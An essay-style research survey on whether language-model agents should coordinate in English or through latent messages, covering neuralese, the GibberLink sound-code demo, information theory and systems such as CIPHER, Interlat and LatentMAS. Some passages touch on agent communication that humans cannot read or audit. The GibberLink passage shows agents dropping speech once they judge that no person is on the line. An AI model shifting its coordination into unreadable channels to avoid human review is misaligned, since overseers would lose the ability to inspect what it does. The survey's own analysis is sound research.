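# Natural language between AI agents: a lossy compatibility layer or a native coordination medium?

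## How language-model agents pass messages, and the two views of why they use English

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, a memory and a task, so that it can act as well as answer. Developers often run several at once, with one planning, others searching or writing code, and another checking the result. Most agents pass information to one another in writing, using English, another human language, or a simple data format built from English words. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that ran at the same time and sent 2.7 million messages while solving one mathematical problem.

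Researchers disagree about whether agents should use human language to communicate with each other. Some regard it as an inefficient translation, kept for human readers and older systems. Others point out that language models are trained on human language, and see no better medium. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the word "native" in different senses. Those senses are hard to separate without knowing what happens inside the models when one agent writes to another.

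### One handoff, step by step

Suppose a planner agent has read a bug report from an online shop and must tell a coder agent what to change. The planner's input is a description of its role, the bug report and some of the shop's code. The terms used below come from *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text messages.

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token and any relevant earlier text. Each layer also stores two more vectors per token: a key, which is used to measure how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. These keys and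 values make up the KV cache. An input of 2,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers produces 64,000 key-value pairs. This phase is called prefill, and the model processes all the input tokens in parallel.

The model writes more slowly, one token at a time. It turns its latest hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software samples one token according to those scores. The model then runs on that token, adds an entry to the cache, and produces scores for the next token. The planner repeats this process to write: "The payment call fails when the bank is slow. Retry it up to three times and double the wait each time. Leave refunds alone."

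The coder receives only that string, not the planner's hidden states or KV cache. The coder's software places the string after the coder's own role description and files and splits it into tokens. Prefill then starts over, producing new embeddings, hidden states and a new cache. Because different text precedes the message, the words "leave refunds alone" produce different hidden states in the coder than they did in the planner, even if both agents run the same model. Liu calls this conversion from one model's numbers to words and back into another model's numbers the "language bottleneck".

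### Prose, structured text and latent messages

The planner could have sent the same instruction as structured text, for instance in JSON, a format that labels each item of data:

`{"file": "payments.py", "action": "add_retry", "max_attempts": 3, "wait": "doubling", "exclude": ["refunds"]}`

An ordinary program can check a message like this without a language model. For example, it can reject one that lacks a file name or gives the number of attempts as "a few". But the two models handle JSON much as they handle prose, because both are text. The planner still samples the message token by token, including the braces and quotation marks, the coder still reads those tokens, and "exclude" still has its English meaning.

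To send a latent message, the sender's software inserts embeddings, hidden states or KV cache entries directly into the receiver's computation, so the sender samples no text and the receiver reads none. If it transfers the planner's whole KV cache, the coder can continue as though it had read the bug report and everything else in the planner's input. This requires access to both models' internals, and the models must either share an architecture or have a trained component that converts one model's numbers into the other's. The log would contain the instruction about refunds in the first two versions and arrays of numbers in the third.

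A popular name for messages that people cannot read is "neuralese". *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) proposed the word before language-model agents existed. Its agents were small neural networks that learned to play cooperative games. In one, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other, and they exchanged vectors of real numbers at each step. The networks learned the messages and the driving together, so nobody had decided what the vectors meant. They might have encoded the cars' coordinates, or only signaled when a car entered or left the crossing.

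Andreas and colleagues built a dictionary between vectors and short English phrases. They treat two messages as equivalent if both leave a listener with the same belief about the speaker's situation. For a vector *z* and a phrase *z′*, they compute *q(z, z′)*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie) between the beliefs that *z* and *z′* produce, averaged over the contexts where both are likely to occur. They then choose the phrase with the lowest *q*. For simplified games with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that a rational listener who receives a translation with *q* of at most *D* loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward.

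They chose not to match messages by the action each one causes, and they give a small example to explain why. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked large or small. "Many" is the more accurate translation of "hexagon", but in their game only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever. A translator that matched messages only by the actions they cause would therefore mislead anyone reading the translations.

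The meaning of "neuralese" has since broadened. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) traces the word from the vectors of 2017 to a scenario in which a single model reasons at length without writing its thoughts down, and then to a Microsoft safety report that applies it to any AI reasoning or communication that people cannot see or cannot understand. Latent messages between language-model agents are neuralese in this loose sense. Unlike the original kind, many of them did not come from joint training, and the sender just exposes numbers it had computed for its own use.

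### What deployed teams use

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes teams of coding agents that communicate in text. Each agent has a mailbox, a JSON file on the user's disk, whose entries are either plain text or structured messages such as a request to shut down or to approve a plan. Agents also claim work from a shared task list, and file locks prevent two of them from claiming the same item. The feature is experimental and off by default, but it sensibly reserves fixed formats for the few events on which software must act and uses plain text for everything else.

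Other Anthropic designs pass even more through files. In a February 2026 engineering post, Anthropic described parallel agents that share a code repository and reserve a task by writing a text file with the task's name to a common folder. In another 2026 post, it described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that use structured documents to carry context from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that writes each helper a task description with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.

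A user of the coding product can open any agent's transcript and type a message to that agent. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* recommends that people and agents work in the same shared threads, "so anyone can pick up where anyone left off". Human involvement is a good reason to use English whether or not English suits the agents, so we cannot learn much from current practice about which view is right. The largest case on record, OpenAI's mathematical work, does not help either, because OpenAI gives the number of messages but not their form.

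### The two views

The compatibility-layer view is that agents use English because people and existing systems need it, and that agents would coordinate better through some other medium if they didn't have to meet that need.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) state the view most fully in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* They treat writing as a function from a model's internal states to strings of tokens. Many different states produce the same string, so a receiver cannot recover the original state from the string, and they expect the resulting errors to build up over a long exchange. They argue that messages between agents should serve "executable state exchange" rather than readable dialogue. The sender would encode its state as a structured array of numbers, and the receiver would decode the array to approximately recover that state. They also argue that because models were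 trained to predict the next token, they never learned to keep reliable track of roles, task boundaries or who depends on whom. They would keep natural language, but as a "human-facing debugging interface". Their argument is theoretical, supported by other groups' reports of agent teams that lost track of what they were doing. Those failures could come from the medium, but they could equally come from the training weaknesses the paper describes, in which case changing the medium alone would not fix them.

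On the native-medium view, English would remain a good medium for agents, or the best one, even if no person ever read a message. Support for this view is more scattered. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) compares language-model agents with the formal agent languages of earlier decades and observes that agents who write in natural language do not need a rigid shared ontology (a fixed list of terms with agreed meanings). They can ask what a term means, settle on an answer and change how they write as they go. None of these advantages depends on a human reader. The survey also raises doubts about efficiency once thousands of agents talk to one another.

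If English is merely a good medium for agents, something else may still be better, and both camps are right. Only the claim that English is the best medium contradicts the compatibility-layer view's prediction. That view's claim about causes is compatible with English being either good or best. Developers may well have chosen English for their own convenience and hit on the best medium anyway. This would not be a great coincidence, because the human writing that makes English convenient for developers is also what the models learned from.

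Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, take a position that doesn't fit neatly into either view. They describe language as a shared codebook, in which a word is an index and the receiver holds the content. They conclude that language belongs at a model's boundary, not in its internal representation, although a model that stops using language internally becomes harder to audit. Whether agents should then use language with each other depends on where one draws the boundary. A planner and a coder that run the same model on the same job might count as one system, with the message inside it, while two companies' agents negotiating a price are plainly two systems. Xie and Alanwar see no reason for two machines to keep to a code whose pace suits human listeners. People may want readable messages for reasons unrelated to how well agents coordinate, but neither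 view, as stated, accounts for those reasons.

### Four senses of "native"

A medium might be native to language-model agents because they compute in it, were trained on it, settle on it when free to choose, or coordinate best in it. Arguments in this field easily shift from one of these meanings to another.

After the planner has read the bug report, its understanding of the problem exists as hidden states and cache entries. In this computational sense, latent messages are native and English is foreign, which is what Zhou and colleagues mean by a mismatch between language and vector spaces. But a hidden state is native only to the model that computed it. A coder built on another model can't interpret it until someone has worked out how the first model's space maps onto the second's.

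Judged by training rather than computation, English is native to language models and latent messages are foreign. A coder that reads "retry it up to three times" has seen many similar instructions, because its training consisted largely of predicting the next token in human text. JSON and program code are native in this sense too, since the text that models learn from contains plenty of both. Ordinary training never gives a model another model's hidden states in place of its input. Zhou and colleagues concede this point about training but consider it a defect of the models.

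Baronchelli reports an experiment in which groups of ten agents, free to choose their own words, played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running Qwen, a family of Chinese models, labelled the objects "red", "green" and so on, though they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time over the last 20 rounds. For agents from different groups the figure was 16%, even after the researchers had matched up the objects to make agreement as high as possible. The agents had kept English words but given them meanings that held only within the group. In a simulated town, agents began saying "clean null" for a claim that had been properly tested and showed no effect, and one of them then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. An English speaker can read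 the code but needs to know what the tool counts as a proper test to understand it.

These agents could choose their words, but as language models answering in text, they could send only words. The agents of Andreas and colleagues started with a channel for vectors and no language, and they ended up using vectors. Both results follow at least partly from the channels and starting language that the experimenters supplied.

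The best medium for coordination depends on who the partner is. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) cites 2025 work by Toquebiau and colleagues, who trained agents to describe their observations in a language that people had defined. These agents adapted better to new partners than agents that had evolved their own code. A private code works well between the agents that developed it, but a newcomer has not learned it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) finds that language-model agents whose partners come from independent developers rely heavily on what the things in their environment ordinarily mean. This lets them use cues that agents trained by trial and error alone struggle to exploit, but it also gives them a second, competing way to coordinate, and agents that do not choose consistently between the two do worse. Liu expects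 latent messages to work better between two closely coupled agents with a common latent space, a tight limit on delay and no user who needs to see the message, and text to work better where organisations or people have to work together.

The compatibility-layer view's prediction concerns only this last sense. The fact that models compute in vectors does not establish this prediction, nor does their training on English refute it.

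### The voice agents that switched to sound codes

In early 2025 a video circulated in which two voice agents seemed to stop using English. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the demonstration, GibberLink, at a London hackathon run by the speech company ElevenLabs. One agent was trying to get a hotel room for a wedding, and the other played the hotel's booking system. When the caller said it was an AI, the booking agent proposed switching modes, and they continued in chirps like those of an old modem. Xie and Alanwar open their review with this scene and describe the agents as having dropped English.

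Starkov, one of the developers, says in answers reproduced in *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that the agents did not invent the protocol. They were prompted to switch to it if they believed the other party was also an AI agent, and had a software function to call once the other party agreed. The function ended the voice call and started ggwave, an existing program for sending data over sound, which continued "the same LLM thread". According to the documentation of *ggwave*, the program converts a string such as "hello python" into a sound wave and back into the string at the other end. Anyone can play the video to the program's web page and read the messages.

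The switch changed only the carrier between the models, and the language stayed the same. Before and after the switch, one model wrote text and the other read it. In the voice call, a synthesiser spoke the text and a recogniser transcribed it. Later, ggwave converted the text into tones and back into text.

ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* gives a somewhat different account, in which the agents sent structured data instead of words. It also mentions text on the two screens asking about dates and the number of guests. A later ElevenLabs page, *Gibberlink*, gives a JSON sample with a guest count and an arrival date. If that version is right, the agents changed the form of their messages from prose to structured text, but they were still writing and reading tokens.

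The code was also not clearly faster than talking. TechRadar's *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language* called it "higher-speed audio communication", but ggwave carries 8 to 16 bytes per second, and a plain English letter takes up one byte. Someone speaking 150 words a minute gets through about 15 letters and spaces a second. Any saving has to come from skipping speech synthesis, which Starkov said was the waste the project was meant to avoid.

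Speech was the compatibility layer in the demonstration. The agents used it because a person might have been on the line, and they could drop it once they knew that nobody was. They still exchanged English text, but the developers had built the system that way, so this isn't evidence of what the agents would have chosen. Latent messages would hardly have been an option on that audio channel, because ggwave would have taken more than eight minutes to send a single hidden state of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each.

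## What is lost when a model's internal state is put into words

The compatibility-layer view depends on the claim that an agent loses part of what it has worked out when it writes a message, and that its partner does worse as a result. Hardly anyone disputes the loss. The literature often treats it as proof of harm, although it is much less clear that the receiver needed the missing information.

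### The argument, premise by premise

The function that Zhou and colleagues use to represent writing takes points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions to strings from a discrete set, and it is many-to-one. The planner in the online-shop example might be certain that the slow bank is the only cause of the bug, or might think it the likeliest of three causes, and write "The payment call fails when the bank is slow" either way. The best the coder can do is form an estimate *ĥ* of the planner's state *h*, and the two will almost never be equal. To express their claim that such errors accumulate, Zhou and colleagues write the total loss over *T* rounds as

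`L_cascade = Σ(t = 1…T) E_j[ ‖h_t(j) − ĥ_t(j)‖² ]`

where *h_t(j)* is the state of agent *j* at round *t*, *ĥ_t(j)* is the state recovered from its message, and *E_j* is an average over the agents. They hold that this sum has a lower bound above zero, which better prompts or added memory cannot remove.

Most of this argument is sound. A model with fixed weights reaches only one state for each text it could have read, so its states don't form a continuum, but there are still vastly more of them than there are short messages. If two different states lead to the same string, no receiver can tell from the string alone which state produced it, so some error is unavoidable.

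The claim that errors accumulate is weaker. The total is a sum of squared distances, so it grows with each imperfect exchange even if the agents understand each other better every time. An error in one round makes the next round worse only if the agents' updates magnify it, and Zhou and colleagues assume nothing about the updates that would guarantee this. Agents can also discover their errors by asking a question or running the code.

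The formula also measures how closely the coder reconstructs the planner's state, but the coder should end up in a different state because it has different work to do. If the agents run different models, the distance between their states isn't defined.

The argument is theoretical and does not measure the loss. Builders of latent systems use the same premise as motivation. For instance, *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) starts from the position that reducing internal states to tokens limits the depth and nuance an agent can transmit.

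Interpretability research comes closest to measuring one term in the formula. Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, trained pairs of models that they call natural language autoencoders. One model, the verbalizer, describes a target model's hidden state in text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction match the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for recovery no better than always guessing the average vector.

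*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. In a separate experiment with Qwen, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.70 with a fifth of the training data behind Anthropic's figure of 0.75. Translating an internal state into English and back therefore loses roughly 20 to 40% of the variance, even when the models doing the translation in each direction have been trained for it. An ordinary message between agents would presumably lose far more, since nobody optimised it for reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the score compares vectors, not claims, so a good score does not show that the description was true. It also does not show whether the lost variance mattered to any task.

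Quoting what the target model had just read also recovers a good part of the variance, because a hidden state largely re-encodes recent text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a verbalizer that received 12 consecutive hidden states and tended to copy from the source text, in runs averaging 11.2 tokens, against 2.8 for the ordinary version. To see how much copying could explain, the researchers trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description. It scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system.

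### Bits in a token and bits in a vector

Advocates of latent messages often compare the bandwidths of tokens and hidden states. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂ 128,000 bits, or about 17. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, occupies 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many. Liu's survey gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, calculated the same way.

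Agents send more than one token, however. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for sending hidden states, calculates the limit for a whole message. A message of *K* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V* carries at most *K* log₂ *V* bits, or about 1,101 bits for 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000. The planner's three sentences about the payment call, at roughly 27 tokens, carry at most about 460 bits. Matching the storage size of one vector would take about 3,900 tokens, or several pages. Real English carries well below these limits because it is partly predictable. For example, a reader who has seen "Leave refunds" can nearly guess "alone". Liu concedes that longer messages carry more, and attributes the practical problem to limited message lengths and to what the sender leaves out.

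The figure for the vector is more misleading than the one for the token. It measures the space needed to store any 4,096 numbers at that precision, which is 65,536 bits. Information, in Claude Shannon's sense, is a reduction in uncertainty. With the weights fixed, the planner's 2,000 tokens of input completely determine its hidden state, so the state can't carry more information than those tokens do. That limit is at most about 34,000 bits, just over half the space the state takes up. The KV cache is far larger but has the same limit.

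The amount of information about the task is usually even smaller. If the coder has to choose among eight equally likely fixes, it needs only three bits, which a word or two can supply. A huge vector might contain none of those bits. Peng and colleagues add a similar caveat to their own bound, noting that the effective capacity of a continuous message depends on its numerical precision and on whether the receiver can interpret it.

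### The receiver could recompute the state

The input text determines the hidden state, so the planner can transmit its state as text without loss by forwarding everything it has read and written, including its role description, the bug report, the code and its own reasoning. A coder that runs the same weights on the same tokens will compute the same hidden states and KV cache, apart from rounding differences between machines.

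The text can also be recovered from the states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different texts produce different hidden states at the last token in decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. They prove that this holds with probability one over the random starting weights and that ordinary training preserves it. They also tested six models on 100,000 texts and found no exceptions in about five billion comparisons.

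Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the text from one layer's hidden states. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using the small model GPT-2, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds on average. They call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that recovery therefore always has a single correct answer, and that the only difficulty is computing it.

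The planner's hidden states therefore keep all the information in the text it read, and the loss comes when it writes only 27 tokens after reading 2,000. A vector of numbers with room for only 460 bits would also have to leave information out.

A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, makes the point general. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between agents. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* a message computed from *C*. Then

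*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

where *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They also show that the best possible predictor given *C* makes no more errors than the best possible predictor given *M*. The proof is short: anyone who holds *C* can generate *M* from it and then do whatever a reader of *M* would have done.

This argument applies to any medium. A latent message is also computed from *C*, so it cannot give the coder more information about the answer than the full text would. The same theorem also partly supports Zhou and colleagues. The planner samples its text message from its internal states, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the complete set of those states. A latent message containing all of them is therefore at least as informative about the answer as the text message, and at most as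 informative as everything the planner read.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction that a single agent should do at least as well as a team. They used questions that require linking several facts, gave the single agent and the team the same total number of thinking tokens, and tried models from three families. In the simplest kind of team, a planner split the question into steps, workers took the steps in order and passed their results forward in text, and an aggregator wrote the answer. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct and this team 37.6%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the team led 36.4% to 29.0%. They report that at every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

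The 1.4-point gap suggests that handing work over in text lowered scores only slightly on these questions. But the gap doesn't isolate the effect of using English, because the team also had to divide its thinking budget, and no comparison team passed hidden states.

### Missing information, repeated work and information that is hard to use

A coder that has the full text and unlimited time gains nothing from a latent message. Real coders may have neither, so a latent message could help them by supplying missing information, saving computation, or putting information they already have into a form they can use. These benefits have different implications for the dispute.

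If the coder never saw the bug report, giving it either the report itself or a KV cache computed from the report would help. An improvement from the cache would therefore show that the planner's message left something out, but not that the missing information couldn't be put into text.

If the coder does get the report, it still has to process 2,000 tokens and perhaps repeat the planner's reasoning. A transferred cache provides the same information but spares the coder some of that work. The savings in time and money can be worthwhile whether or not the coder's answers improve.

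The remaining case needs a different notion of information, because Shannon's places no limit on the receiver's ability to compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. They begin with a set *V* of predictors that the receiver is able to run. (This *V* has nothing to do with vocabulary size.) *H_V(Y | X)* is the lowest average log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what turns out to be true, that any predictor in *V* can achieve when it predicts *Y* from *X*. *H_V(Y | ∅)* is the same quantity without access to *X*. The usable information that *X* gives about *Y* is the difference:

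*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)*

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. With a more limited receiver, the two can differ widely, as in their example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about any question, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader who knows English and cannot break the cipher learns almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it increases the usable information.

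Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The two papers agree about the effect and seem to disagree mostly about the word "information". In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument using AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games using only the rules and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. On Shannon's account, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which they take as a sign that the account omits what observers with limited computing power can extract from data.

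An agent's conclusions are a little like decrypted text. Suppose the planner reasons for a long time and discovers that a forgotten configuration file sets the timeout for payments. The coder has the same files, so in Shannon's sense it already has this information, but it might never find it, and one sentence from the planner would be enough to point it out. The concept of usable information explains why messages, whether in words or vectors, help even between agents that have read the same text.

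Words can be easier for another model to use than raw hidden states, because models learn to read token embeddings at their input, and hidden states look quite unlike them. Peng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's final hidden state vectors were on average about 140 times as long as its input embeddings. Feeding them unaltered to another copy of the model would deliver plenty of Shannon information, but in a form the receiver had never learned to read, so StateBridge rotates and rescales them first. But a well-aligned latent message could include half-finished work that a planning agent would not have written down.

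Only experiments can show which of these effects is larger. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) warns that higher accuracy alone does not establish that a latent message informed its receiver.

Tran and Kiela add a case in which a short text message could work better than the full context. Models use long inputs imperfectly, and irrelevant material can distract them. The data-processing inequality compares the message with the full context, not with the part that the model effectively uses. A planner that reads a long bug report and passes on only the relevant part may help the coder more than one that forwards the whole report. A complete KV cache also preserves the distractions, so it may not be the ideal message either.

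### Loss relative to what the receiver needs

How much a message can safely leave out depends on what counts as an error. Rate–distortion theory studies the fewest bits needed to keep error below a chosen level. Zhou and colleagues define error as the squared distance between two hidden states, so every omitted detail adds to it, such as the name of the customer who complained or the order in which the planner opened the files. If an error is instead a patch that fails its tests, a message can omit all of these details without adding to the error.

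Zhou and colleagues in effect accept that a message need not preserve the sender's whole state. In their alternative, the receiver has to recover that state only "within the collaborative representation subspace", meaning the part that matters for working together. But if only that part has to survive, English's failure to preserve the whole state is no longer an objection to using it.

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, measured this trade-off for text summaries. A small model, the compressor, reads a long document and a question and writes a summary. A second, usually larger model, the predictor, answers the question from the summary alone. The researchers estimate the mutual information between document and summary by comparing how probable the summary is given its own document with how probable it is across all the documents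 in the sample. They divide this estimate by the summary's length to get a rate in bits per token, and they define distortion as one minus the accuracy of the answers.

When compressors were told to summarize synthetic clinical records in three, six or nine sentences, accuracy and mutual information hardly changed. The extra sentences in the longer summaries evidently contained information the predictor didn't need. In a test on research reports, GPT-4o scored 2.3% higher with lossy summaries from a 14-billion-parameter compressor than with the uncompressed search results, at 28.1% of the cost.

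The amount of useful information in a summary also depended heavily on the model that wrote it. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen compressor was 4.6 times as concise and 1.6 times as accurate as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and it packed 5.5 times as much information about the document into each token. Both models wrote ordinary text from the same vocabulary, so most of what the weaker one lost must be due to the model rather than the medium. When the compression step went wrong, the summary contained an incorrect answer 36.3% of the time, no answer 33.3% of the time, and an answer lacking necessary details 30.4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues are right to worry about harmful omissions, which made up nearly two-thirds of these failures.

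The compressor was given the question, which limits these results, because a planner can rarely predict everything its coder will need. Halfway through the job, the coder may find that refunds and payments share a function, and need the reason it was told to leave refunds alone. The planner may have left that reason out of its message. If the planner had passed on its whole KV cache, it would not have had to predict what the coder would need later.

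I think the bandwidth argument too often omits this, although it is a better reason for latent messages than the raw bit count.

The coder could instead ask a follow-up question or open the bug report itself. He and colleagues mainly studied single exchanges, so their figures do not show how much information such a question would recover.

### Discrete symbols as a way of removing noise

The many-to-one map can also remove noise. Two planners in slightly different states can both write "three", so if the difference between them was noise, it does not reach the coder. Digital telephone lines work the same way. Each relay rounds the signal to the nearest permitted value, so small disturbances do not build up along the line as they would in an analogue signal. This matters for the claim that errors accumulate over rounds, because collapsing similar states into one message also stops small errors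 from being passed on.

Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021; a different Liu from the survey's author) tested the idea in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, using neural networks with several interacting modules. Their motivating example is the word "cat", which people share even though each has a different idea of cats. They cut each vector passing between modules into *G* segments and replaced each segment with the nearest of *L* vectors from a shared codebook, learned along with the rest of the network. With *G* = 15 and *L* = 30, the modules can still send about 10²² different messages.

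They proved upper bounds on the gap between a network's average performance on a sample of *n* messages and its performance in general. For continuous messages with *m* dimensions, the bound grows with *m* ln(4√(*nm*)) and has an extra term for sensitivity to small changes in the message. For discrete messages, *G* ln *L* replaces *m* ln(4√(*nm*)), and the extra term disappears. In their example, *G* ln *L* is about 51, while *m* ln(4√(*nm*)) exceeds 700,000 for a vector of 100,000 dimensions. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap, so the experiments matter more than the bounds.

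In a test of visual reasoning, discrete messages with eight segments raised a transformer's accuracy from 76.0% to 88.0% on questions about pairs of objects, and from 57.3% to 62.7% on questions about three. On questions about single objects, where there was less to communicate, it rose only from 97.8% to 98.8%. The researchers also report significant gains in predicting movement in six of eight Atari games, though only five of their p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. Making other parts of the networks discrete instead gave worse results, which suggests that the benefit was specific to communication.

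These modules were parts of small networks and were trained together with a codebook made for the task. Agents inherit English, which nobody has fitted to the distinctions that matter in a particular task. The result therefore shows that discreteness can help, but not that English words make the right distinctions. Liu and colleagues note that discrete messages can reduce what a network can express, and suggest combining them with continuous ones. StateBridge uses a mild version of this compromise. After aligning a hidden state, it moves the state 30% of the way towards the nearest token embedding, to keep it close to the inputs the receiver was trained on.

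Others argue that sampling a token discards useful information as well as noise. Liu's survey lists this lost information as the alternatives a model considered, their relative probabilities, and the model's uncertainty. If the planner's state favours the slow bank over an expired session by 55 to 45, but it writes only "the bank", the coder may spend an hour on the wrong fault.

Much of what is lost at sampling is uncertainty about wording. A planner agent may be undecided between "retry" and "try again" while being quite sure what the coder agent should do, and its token probabilities mix this uncertainty with real doubt about what caused the failure. Putting the real doubt into words takes little bandwidth. A whole-number percentage takes less than seven bits, and "probably the bank, otherwise an expired session" takes about ten tokens. The difficulty is that the planner has to recognise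 its doubt as something the coder needs and report it accurately. If it can't, a latent message might still convey the doubt.

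## Sending internal states instead of words: how it works and whether the receiver uses the content

Several groups have built systems that send latent messages, and they mostly report higher accuracy than a single agent or a team that communicates in text. But accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the messages' content. In 2026, researchers began to test for this by giving the receiver a message about a different problem and checking whether its answers got worse.

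### Averaged embeddings and sequences of hidden states

CIPHER, a method that Pham and colleagues introduced in 2023 for debates between models, stays closest to ordinary text. The sender computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as it would before writing. The software then skips the sampling step, multiplies each token's embedding by that token's probability, and adds up the results:

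`e = Σ p(v) · E(v)`

Here *p(v)* is the probability of token *v*, *E(v)* is its embedding, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The receiver takes the averaged vector *e* as input in place of a token's embedding. If the planner's next token is "bank" with probability 0.55 and "session" with probability 0.45, the coder receives a vector between the embeddings of those two tokens. Both agents need the same embedding table, because the average is a point in that table's space. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* lists CIPHER among the methods that beat text messages or a single agent in their developers' own tests.

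Interlat, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sends hidden states. The sender writes a plan in text, and the software saves the last-layer hidden state from which the model chose each token, so a 400-token plan yields 400 vectors. An adapter, made up of a small attention layer and a projection, rescales these vectors into a form the receiver can process. The software then inserts them between two special markers in the receiver's input, after the task description.

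The receiver also has to learn what the vectors mean. During training, the software replaces a random share of the early vectors with the embeddings of the plan's words, so that the receiver starts from something familiar. When the researchers left out this mixing, the success rate on familiar tasks dropped from 70.48% to 33.10%. Leaving out only the adapter lowered it to 4.05%.

Those tasks come from ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as receiver, Interlat completed 70.48% of familiar tasks and 65.42% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 64.29% and 62.44% when the plan was sent as text. A single agent fine-tuned on complete written plans completed 67.14% and 64.93%, so Interlat's advantage over it on unfamiliar tasks was only half a point. On a set of mathematics problems, the same kind of single agent scored 38.35%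 and Interlat scored 36.88%, although Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

Interlat's largest gain is in speed. Its developers found that shortening the message to eight vectors cut the time needed to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39, a factor of about 24. A sender trained to compress its messages needed 0.20 seconds. With those compressed messages, the receiver completed 66.43% of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks it completed 60.45%, less than the 62.19% it completed with no message.

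### Handing over the KV cache

LatentMAS requires no training. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a chain of four agents (a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver) that all run the same model. The planner processes its role description and the question. Instead of writing, it then feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. A hidden state makes a poor input, so the software first multiplies it by a matrix *W_a*, computed once from the model's own weights:

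`W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in`

*W_in* is the table of input embeddings, *W_out* is the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores, and *W_out⁺* is its pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a non-square matrix. Only the solver writes text. When the planner finishes its wordless steps, the software copies its KV cache from every layer, including the entries for its prompt, and places the copy in front of the critic's own cache. The critic adds its entries, and the software passes the longer cache to the refiner.

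Zou and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks. Compared with the same chain communicating in text, LatentMAS was on average 2.8% more accurate and four times as fast, and it produced 70.8% fewer output tokens. In a second arrangement, where several specialists report to a summarizer, it was 4.6% more accurate and 4.3 times as fast, and it produced 83.7% fewer output tokens. Results on individual benchmarks varied. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 5.1 points on a set of short programming tasks, while the 4-billion model lost 1.6 points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

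A single agent was usually faster than either kind of team. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model took 97 seconds alone, with 89.2% accuracy. It took 260 seconds with LatentMAS, with 92.3% accuracy, and 1,579 seconds as a text team, with 90.0% accuracy.

Zou and colleagues call the transfer lossless and prove that an agent that receives the cache produces the same output as one that receives its predecessors' outputs directly as input. The proof guarantees that the information arrives, but not that it is useful to the receiver.

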